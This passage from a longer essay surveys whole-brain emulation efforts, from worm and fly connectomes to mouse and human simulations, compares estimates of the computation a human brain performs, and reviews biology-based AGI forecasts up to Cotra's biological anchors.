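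Researchers spent 15 years making the first map of a worm's neurons, tracing them in coloured ink on printed photographs. It cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent projects on flies and larval zebrafish. A 2024 map of a female fly's brain took 33 person-years to proofread. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia research campus and partners. It covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years to proofread, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). The male fly's map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal within a single animal from the senses to the neurons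 that drive the muscles.

A mouse brain is a much bigger undertaking. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging all 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million and proofreading them another $7–21 billion. Schons, who quotes the estimate, adds that 20 electron microscopes would have to run for about five years and that the whole job could take 17 years.

He now thinks that a mouse map could take about five years and cost $100 million. He reports that Google's PATHFINDER software reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart.

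Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million for proofreading alone, so $100 million for the whole project is optimistic. Elsewhere in his essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Nobody has used the new methods on anything close to a whole mouse brain. E11 Bio demonstrated its labels on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one part in 45,000 of a mouse brain.

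Schons's extrapolation puts the cost for a human brain at about $100 billion. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in it. At that rate, proofreading all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million people one year.

### Recording the activity

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. To learn this, researchers need recordings from living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

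Researchers usually record large numbers of neurons with calcium imaging. They engineer an animal so that its neurons contain a protein that glows when the neurons are active, and film the glow. The method is slow. In the best zebrafish dataset, the microscope captured each neuron about once a second, while some zebrafish neurons can fire 40 to 50 spikes a second. Electrodes can record every spike, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells. The zebrafish data are still unusually valuable because the team then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, which will provide both activity and wiring data for one animal. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

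Light scatters so much in mouse brain tissue that microscopes can make out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology, apart from very speculative ones, that could record all 70 million neurons at a useful speed. Given enough money and time, researchers could probably map the structure of a whole mouse or human brain, but they may never be able to record all of its activity. If they can't, they would have to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, after learning how to do this in smaller animals. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

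### Working out how each neuron behaves

Even good recordings of brain activity are not enough to determine how a model should work. A fairly simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters, and very different settings can produce similar activity. A model can therefore match the recordings without working the way the brain does.

Researchers learn more by activating neurons themselves. With optogenetics, they engineer neurons to respond to light, then switch one on and watch what the others do. A fly's brain has about 20 billion pairs of neurons to test this way, counting each direction separately. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal by Pospisil and colleagues to test only the pairs that share a synapse, about one in 10,000, which leaves around two million. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each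 other. Experiments on the worm suggest this is not always true.

### Why the worm is still unsolved

Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, while imaging the activity of its other neurons. They measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that the signals often did not follow the wiring map. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect cells not connected to the releasing neuron by a synapse. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation accounts for them.

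The 1986 map was also a composite of five worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals rather than spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Modellers have to borrow the missing values from other species or adjust them until the results look right. New recordings are difficult because a crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons.

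Existing models are correspondingly limited. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but information passes only from its nervous system to its body. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends information from the body back to the nervous system, and its 136 neurons steer a simulated body along a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts worms. Its developers checked their neuron models against recordings from five neurons and tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. The model covers less than half of the nervous system and essentially one behaviour.

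Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending the predictions to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if the present trend held.

The worm shows that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a nervous system. It does not show that even tiny brains cannot be emulated, because nobody has funded a coordinated attempt to collect the missing data. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the longer report, identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. A 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs would take thousands of hours of experiments. If someone collected this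 data and the emulation still failed, the case that biologists are missing something basic would be much stronger.

### What the fly models reproduce

The most successful model of a whole brain is a simplified fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When neuron i fires, it changes the input to neuron j by

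w · nᵢⱼ · sᵢ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from i to j on the map, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and w is one number shared by the entire brain. The researchers set w so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron involved in feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map, predictions of each neuron's chemical type, or earlier measurements.

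The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. That is impressive for a model with only one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone determines much of what these two circuits do. But biologists already knew both circuits well, and both are simpler than those for courtship or memory. The model's neurons are silent unless stimulated, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

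In early 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected this model to a virtual body that could walk, groom and feed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the 2024 brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. He also owns shares in the company and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the report's favourable account of his model is not fully independent.

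The developers of a digital copy of an insect's brain used no algorithms that prescribe behaviour, according to Ведомости's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026), a Russian press report. This is hard to reconcile with the model's wiring map, which covers the brain but not the nerve cord, where the circuits that move the legs are located. Something other than the copied brain must have turned its commands into steps. Vladimir Arkhipov, a neurobiologist at the Russian Academy of Sciences quoted in the report, points out that the model's neurons are highly simplified.

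The male fly's map does include the nerve cord. Within days of its publication, a graduate student, Evan Smith, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to connect a simulation based on the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft, 新智元 reports, though he had not yet released his code. Running an insect-sized network now clearly takes few resources. To find out whether such a fly is a faithful copy, researchers would have to compare its neural activity with a real fly's and test whether the two behave alike in situations not used to build the model.

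### From a mouse's cortex to a human brain

In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Its neurons are much more detailed than those in the fly model. Each has many branching compartments, and the program calculates the movement of ions and the voltage in each compartment.

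The demonstration showed the cortex at rest, and the announcement reports no test of perception, learning or behaviour. The rest of the brain, with about six-sevenths of a mouse's neurons, is missing. Nobody has mapped all the synapses of a mouse's cortex, so the developers constructed the wiring from data on cell types and the connections between regions. Tadashi Yamazaki, who helped lead the project, called it "only the first step".

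The largest simulation of a human brain includes much less biological detail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to simulate. Computers can therefore simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody knows how to connect those neurons the way a real brain does.

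### Markram's ten-year forecast

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and could happen within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building a detailed model of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow scientific aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it shifted towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023 without producing the simulated human brain he had forecast.

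In 2024 the Blue Brain team published a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The team had no wiring map to copy, so it placed digital neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that this makes the connections realistic only statistically.

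Markram's forecast failed more for lack of data than of computing power. The Fudan simulation reached the right number of neurons only five years after his deadline, but the human wiring map that an emulation would need is still far from complete.

Most specialists are now more cautious. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. Schons's optimistic estimate is that a mouse could be emulated in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, but he allows that the human could take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain built from many people's data rather than a copy of one person. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, so the plan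 looks closer to Markram's forecast than to Schons's.

### Does AGI depend on copying a brain?

Emulation is one of several possible routes to AGI, and hardly anyone who expects AGI within a few years expects it to come from emulation. The difficulty of emulation lowers the chance of AGI only by as much as that route contributed. Suppose someone gives other methods a 30% chance of producing AGI by a certain date, and emulation an independent chance of 5%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95, or 33.5%. Ruling out emulation reduces this to 30%.

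AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while researchers still could not replicate a worm's nervous system, so progress in AI has not depended on copying a brain. Copying a brain is hard largely because researchers cannot measure most of what is inside it. By contrast, AI developers can read every weight in a neural network and duplicate it by copying a file. They still understand little about how their largest models work, so engineers can evidently build a capable system without first understanding it.

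Aircraft are the usual illustration. Schons, for example, compares language models to airplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of muscles and feathers. The history of aviation partly supports the comparison. Inventors spent centuries trying to fly by flapping wings, and the modern airplane descends from George Cayley's decision, around 1800, to use a fixed wing for lift and a separate system for propulsion. But the Wright brothers learned from birds. They steered by twisting their aircraft's wings, after Wilbur noticed that buzzards kept their balance by twisting their wingtips.

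The flight analogy shows that engineers can sometimes match a natural ability without copying the organ behind it, but not that they can do so for intelligence. They have not managed it for every organ. For example, nobody has built a machine that can permanently replace a human liver. The pioneers of flight also agreed on what counted as flying and could measure the lift of a wing in a wind tunnel, advantages that AI researchers lack. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence to help them identify which features of the brain are necessary and which can be left out.

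Whether a machine needs to copy the brain also depends on what people want it to do. An airliner cannot land on a branch or find its own food, but it carries passengers across an ocean. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* compares AI to glass that imitates a diamond's sparkle, and brain emulation to a laboratory-grown diamond, the only one of the two that resembles the real thing. That resemblance is a good reason for neuroscientists to want emulations, but a company that wants software to do office work may not need it.

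### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a more direct argument against imitating people in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, he said, but general methods that could use more computation then overtook those systems. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. Statistical methods won in speech recognition, and neural networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build systems that can discover such things through search and learning.

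If he is right, building AGI does not require neuroscientists to first work out how people think. His examples support this best where a system can get plenty of data or a clear signal of success, such as winning a game. They are weaker evidence about work with few examples and no agreed way to score the result. The essay also gives no dates, and general methods may succeed eventually but still need far more computation than anyone will have in the next ten years.

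Sutton also did not intend *The Bitter Lesson* as a defence of today's language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they learn by imitating human text instead of from their own experience. People who cite the essay in support of near-term AGI therefore need a separate argument that current methods are general enough.

### What AI might still learn from biology

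NeuroAI researchers think that neuroscience still has principles to offer AI. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues argue that language and abstract reasoning rest on older abilities to perceive and act, which people share with other animals and which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must match the behaviour of a living one, including in unfamiliar situations. The Allen Institute likewise suggests that brain emulation could help AI learn more efficiently and use less energy.

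Biology has helped AI research before. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a similar arrangement into an artificial network in 1980, and it became a model for the convolutional networks that transformed computer vision. Sutton's example of general methods winning in vision therefore includes an idea from neuroscience.

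Newer work suggests that detailed wiring maps also contain useful information. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network of about 45,000 neurons that Lappalainen and colleagues built from the wiring of a fly's visual system and trained to detect motion. Its neurons came to respond much like those of real flies, and this depended heavily on having the correct connections. The study shows that wiring helps explain how a fly sees, but not that copying the wiring would improve a machine built for another purpose.

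The case for NeuroAI is strongest for robots and systems that must learn from little data or run on little power. But NeuroAI can be useful without being necessary for AGI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation. Developers have also often made up for inefficient learning with more data and computation.

If such substitutes run out, AGI could be delayed until someone finds the missing principle, whether in a brain or elsewhere. The slow progress of emulation is weak evidence of how long that would take, because researchers can discover a principle without copying a whole brain. Hubel and Wiesel made their discovery by recording from single cells, decades before anyone had mapped the wiring of a whole brain.

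## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Knowing how much computation it takes to do a brain's work would help AI developers even if they don't copy the brain, because a computer that powerful would be enough for human-level intelligence, given the right program. Estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. One modern AI chip can perform thousands of times the lower figure, while reaching the higher one would take more than 200,000 chips.

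A brain does not add and multiply numbers the way a computer does, so nobody can directly count its FLOP. The fullest investigation, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), instead estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. Carlsmith compares this to working out how many bricks it takes to build a bridge across a river that already has one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design could need far fewer.

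Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and suggested several of the arguments, though the conclusions are Carlsmith's own.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells in enough detail to do their job. A cell affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends. A model can therefore leave out much of the cell's internal chemistry, as long as it sends the right signals at the right times. The main calculation is

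10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is based on estimates of roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith relies here on Peter Lennie's study of the brain's energy budget, which found that an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

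The amount of computation per spike is the least certain of the three. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. In a real neuron, the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for modeling this, and Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP also allows for some other complications.

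Carlsmith allows another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a model to work out when each neuron fires, and a similar amount for it to learn. Including both could triple the total, which is a small change for an estimate that spans a factor of 10,000.

The main weakness of the method is that nobody knows which details a model can safely leave out. Neuroscientists lack complete recordings and do not know what most circuits in the brain are for. Better measurements alone might not be enough to find out. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything, the results did not explain how the chip processed information.

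The calculation also assumes that an idle synapse requires no computation. Some brain simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a spike has arrived, which would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one FLOP per update.

### Three other ways to estimate it

A second method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up the computation the machine needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does much more. Artificial networks that predict the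 retina's output need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer work, also applies this method to the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, roughly as many as a person can recognise. He supposes that fully matching people would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up". The underlying problem is that no machine does everything that a piece of visual cortex does, so it is unclear what share of the brain the machine has matched.

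The third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if it used the multiplication circuits in today's chips.

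Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith were confident that matching the brain takes far less computation than the limit. The limit is not a strict ceiling, though, because the brain's operations may not erase bits as a computer's do. In theory, a system can do very complex computations while erasing almost no bits.

The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information, assuming that a well-designed system sensibly balances communication and calculation. Paul Christiano, then another adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain's capacity to communicate was no better than that of a V100, an AI chip from 2017, which suggests that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network, applied to the brain the ratio of FLOP to such steps in eight supercomputers, and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷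 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either calculation, and brains may not share the supercomputers' ratio.

Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgements. The methods are not fully independent, since two of them depend on how often neurons fire, and he warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures. His conclusion is most useful as a rough guide, and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

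### Can one neuron do the work of a whole network?

The main argument for much higher figures concerns dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same signals spread over several. In one set of recordings from living animals, spikes in dendrites were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. Simple models omit these effects and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

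In a 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a cortical neuron by training an artificial neural network to imitate it. They used a detailed computer simulation of the cell because nobody can control all the inputs to a living neuron. They fed random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and trained the network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire. Accurate predictions required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the simulation's NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

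Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The table, based on his comparison, shows how much the choice of model affects the estimate.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP for each neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
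|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of electric currents in the cell | 120 per 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 2 × 10⁷ per millisecond | 2 × 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation that it imitates | Perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

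The seven-layer network gives an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate this simulated cell. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might work, and they released their data so that others could look for one. They also required the network to match the cell's voltage and the timing of each spike very precisely, and the brain may not depend on that much precision.

Amodei suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds them up and applies one simple function to the total, which takes 1,010 FLOP if the function takes ten. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, and each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies the function before passing the result on, the computation rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branches than inputs, and even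 one branch per input would add only about 11 times the original computation.

The tree argument is weaker than it looks because it compares models that recalculate everything at every step. The estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s includes computation for synapses only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives about one spike per millisecond. If a model also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond, it could need a hundred or more times as much computation. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing requires, and the tree argument does not remove that uncertainty.

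### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

Machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached a similarly high figure by a different method in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015). He argued that dendritic spikes make a single neuron comparable to a whole convolutional network of the kind used in computer vision. He estimated that simulating a brain takes at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that machines were unlikely to overtake human intelligence this century.

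He considered this a lower limit because he had left out the changing activity of genes, the chains of reactions among proteins, and the brain's many non-neuronal cells, all of which affect how the brain processes information. Including them may not add much to the total, however. Many of these processes are slow or affect large groups of cells at once, so Carlsmith expects them to take less computation to model than the fast spikes of neurons.

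Steven Byrnes's *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021) breaks Dettmers's total down as follows:

86 billion neurons × 200 time steps a second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (250 dendrite branches × 5)

The two fives stand for the five most recent time steps, which Dettmers included because inputs have lasting effects. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that this formula pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, even though each synapse is on only one branch. A model could first calculate what happens at each synapse and then combine the results for each branch. The numbers of synapses and branches should therefore be added rather than multiplied, which gives 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million.

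Byrnes also sees no need to combine five past states of each synapse with five past states of each branch, because a program can store the neuron's present state and update it. This removes a factor of 25. Most synapses are idle at any moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Together these changes lower the total about 50,000-fold, to around 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is within Carlsmith's main range, but Byrnes says he is only criticising Dettmers's figure and has no estimate of his own. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident in this argument than ever.

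The objection to multiplying synapses by branches is convincing, and it accounts for a factor of more than 200 by itself. Dendrites may still take a lot of computation to model for some other reason, as Beniaguev and colleagues' experiment suggests.

Dettmers also makes a more general argument that does not depend on his formula. He says that brains use so much energy that evolution must have made them extremely efficient, and that it is naive to expect engineers to get general intelligence from much less computation when they do not even know how the brain learns. But evolution selected for brains that needed less food, and could only build them from living cells by modifying earlier brains. A process that uses almost none of a cell's energy, such as charged particles drifting along a fibre, can take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. The arithmetic needed to simulate an efficient brain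 may therefore be a very poor estimate of how much a computer needs to match its intelligence.

### Simulating a neuron and doing its job

High estimates of the brain's FLOP/s mostly measure the computation needed to simulate its parts, but an AI system has to produce only the useful results, which could take far less. For example, simulating the current through every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers would take an enormous number of operations, but a computer can add the same numbers in one operation.

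Some nervous systems contain similar shortcuts. One neuron that helps locusts dodge approaching objects seems to use the physics of its branches and cell body to calculate logarithms, multiply and add, all of which a computer can do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. In simulations of a small part of this circuit, very different settings of the cells and synapses produced much the same rhythm. A programmer who needed only the rhythm could probably generate it without modelling neurons.

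Shortcuts are risky, though, when nobody knows everything a circuit does. Eve Marder, who has spent decades studying the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, and that most computer models fail to reproduce these smooth changes. Researchers know far less about what a shortcut would have to preserve in most of the human brain.

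The physical limit also suggests that the highest figures overstate the useful work. If every neuron did as much ordinary 8-bit arithmetic as Beniaguev and colleagues' network, the brain would need more than its 20 watts even with perfect hardware. A neuron may take more computation to simulate than it usefully performs, just as predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer even though no one could use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than simple models allow.

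### Twenty watts against a kilowatt

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the precision that Carlsmith guesses would be adequate for modelling synapses. It draws up to about 1,000 watts, roughly what 50 brains use. Whether it is less efficient than a brain depends on how much computation the brain's work requires.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | B200 chips | Power | Compared with a brain |
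|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.002 | 2 watts | One-tenth |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2 | 220 watts | 11 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 22 | 22 kilowatts | 1,100 times |
| 10²¹ | 220,000 | 220 megawatts | 11 million times |

Chips are less efficient in practice than these figures suggest, because programs rarely reach a chip's top speed and cooling and networking take extra power. Memory could be a bigger problem than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the built-in memory of more than 500 B200s. Running that many chips takes over half a megawatt, some 25,000 times the brain's power, even if most of their arithmetic units sit idle. A brain avoids much of this energy use by storing information in the same synapses that process it, while a computer constantly moves data between memory and processor. But a machine that matches human performance may not need to store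 a number for every synapse.

The energy gap does not make AGI infeasible, because a machine in a data centre does not have to live on a brain's rations. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 22 kilowatts costs $2.20 an hour, which is less than most people's wages. At 220 megawatts the bill would be $22,000 an hour, and replacing ordinary workers would make no economic sense. The gap therefore matters a great deal if the highest estimates are right and rather little if Carlsmith's are. It matters more for robots, which have to carry their own power supply, and for anyone who wants to run millions of copies. (The power needed to train large models is a separate question, taken up later with the other engineering limits.)

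The brain also proves that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts. This is encouraging for engineers who want better chips, but they can't infer from it how to build such a chip or how long that would take.

### Why enough FLOP/s is not enough

In 2020 Fugaku, the supercomputer that later simulated a mouse's cortex, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, yet nobody knew how to make Fugaku do a person's job. Speed does not make a computer more intelligent if it lacks the right program.

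In machine learning, training produces the program and can take far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Training also needs suitable data or experience. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself, but there is no equally easy way to practise running a company or raising a child.

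If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, today's machines already have enough processing speed to match people. Developers could still lack the training computation, data or ideas to create a program that uses that speed well. Anyone using the brain's FLOP/s to predict when AGI will arrive therefore has to estimate what it would take to create that program as well as to run it.

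## Can comparisons with biology date the arrival of AGI?

Forecasters have tried to date AGI from the brain's computing power since at least the 1980s. The early attempts estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level program but not to create one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra included the computing power needed for training and got a median date of 2052. Many forecasters now think that date is late, though the largest known error in her model concerns algorithmic progress rather than the brain.

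### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated from his work on the retina that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ calculations a second. He extended the trend in computer speeds and predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ calculations a second in 2002, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010.

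The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Moravec's figure for the brain was only about a hundred times lower than Cotra's. At the pace computers were improving, a hundredfold error would put a forecast off by a few years, which does not explain the failure of Moravec's forecast. His larger mistake was to leave out training. In 1988 programmers wrote most AI programs by hand, and it was natural to think that AI mainly lacked a fast enough machine.

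Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, calculated in 2001 that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2023. He allowed more time for the software, and has long given 2029 as the year when machines will reach human level. His hardware forecast was too optimistic. A top consumer graphics card in 2023 cost about $1,600 and could do roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, so $1,000 bought about a fiftieth of what he expected. But AI companies were using data centres with far more computing power than he estimated for a brain, so the price of a home computer did not prevent them from building AGI.

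### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her target is not quite AGI, because such a model would not have to match people at everything. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's study of the brain. Her report, usually known as "Bio Anchors", became very influential. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) mentions a survey in which Cotra's report was the source people most often relied on for their timelines, apart from their own reasoning.

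A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computation AGI needs. Cotra's main anchor was the brain's processing speed. Her central estimate for it was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. She inferred from the ratio of computation to weights in existing networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses.

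She then estimated the cost of training with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs for each second of its experience, and P is its number of weights. K and α are constants that describe how much more data larger models need, so the model has to learn from K·P^α attempts. H, which Cotra calls the "effective horizon length", is the length of each attempt in seconds, or how long the model must act before its performance can be judged. H is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for running a company.

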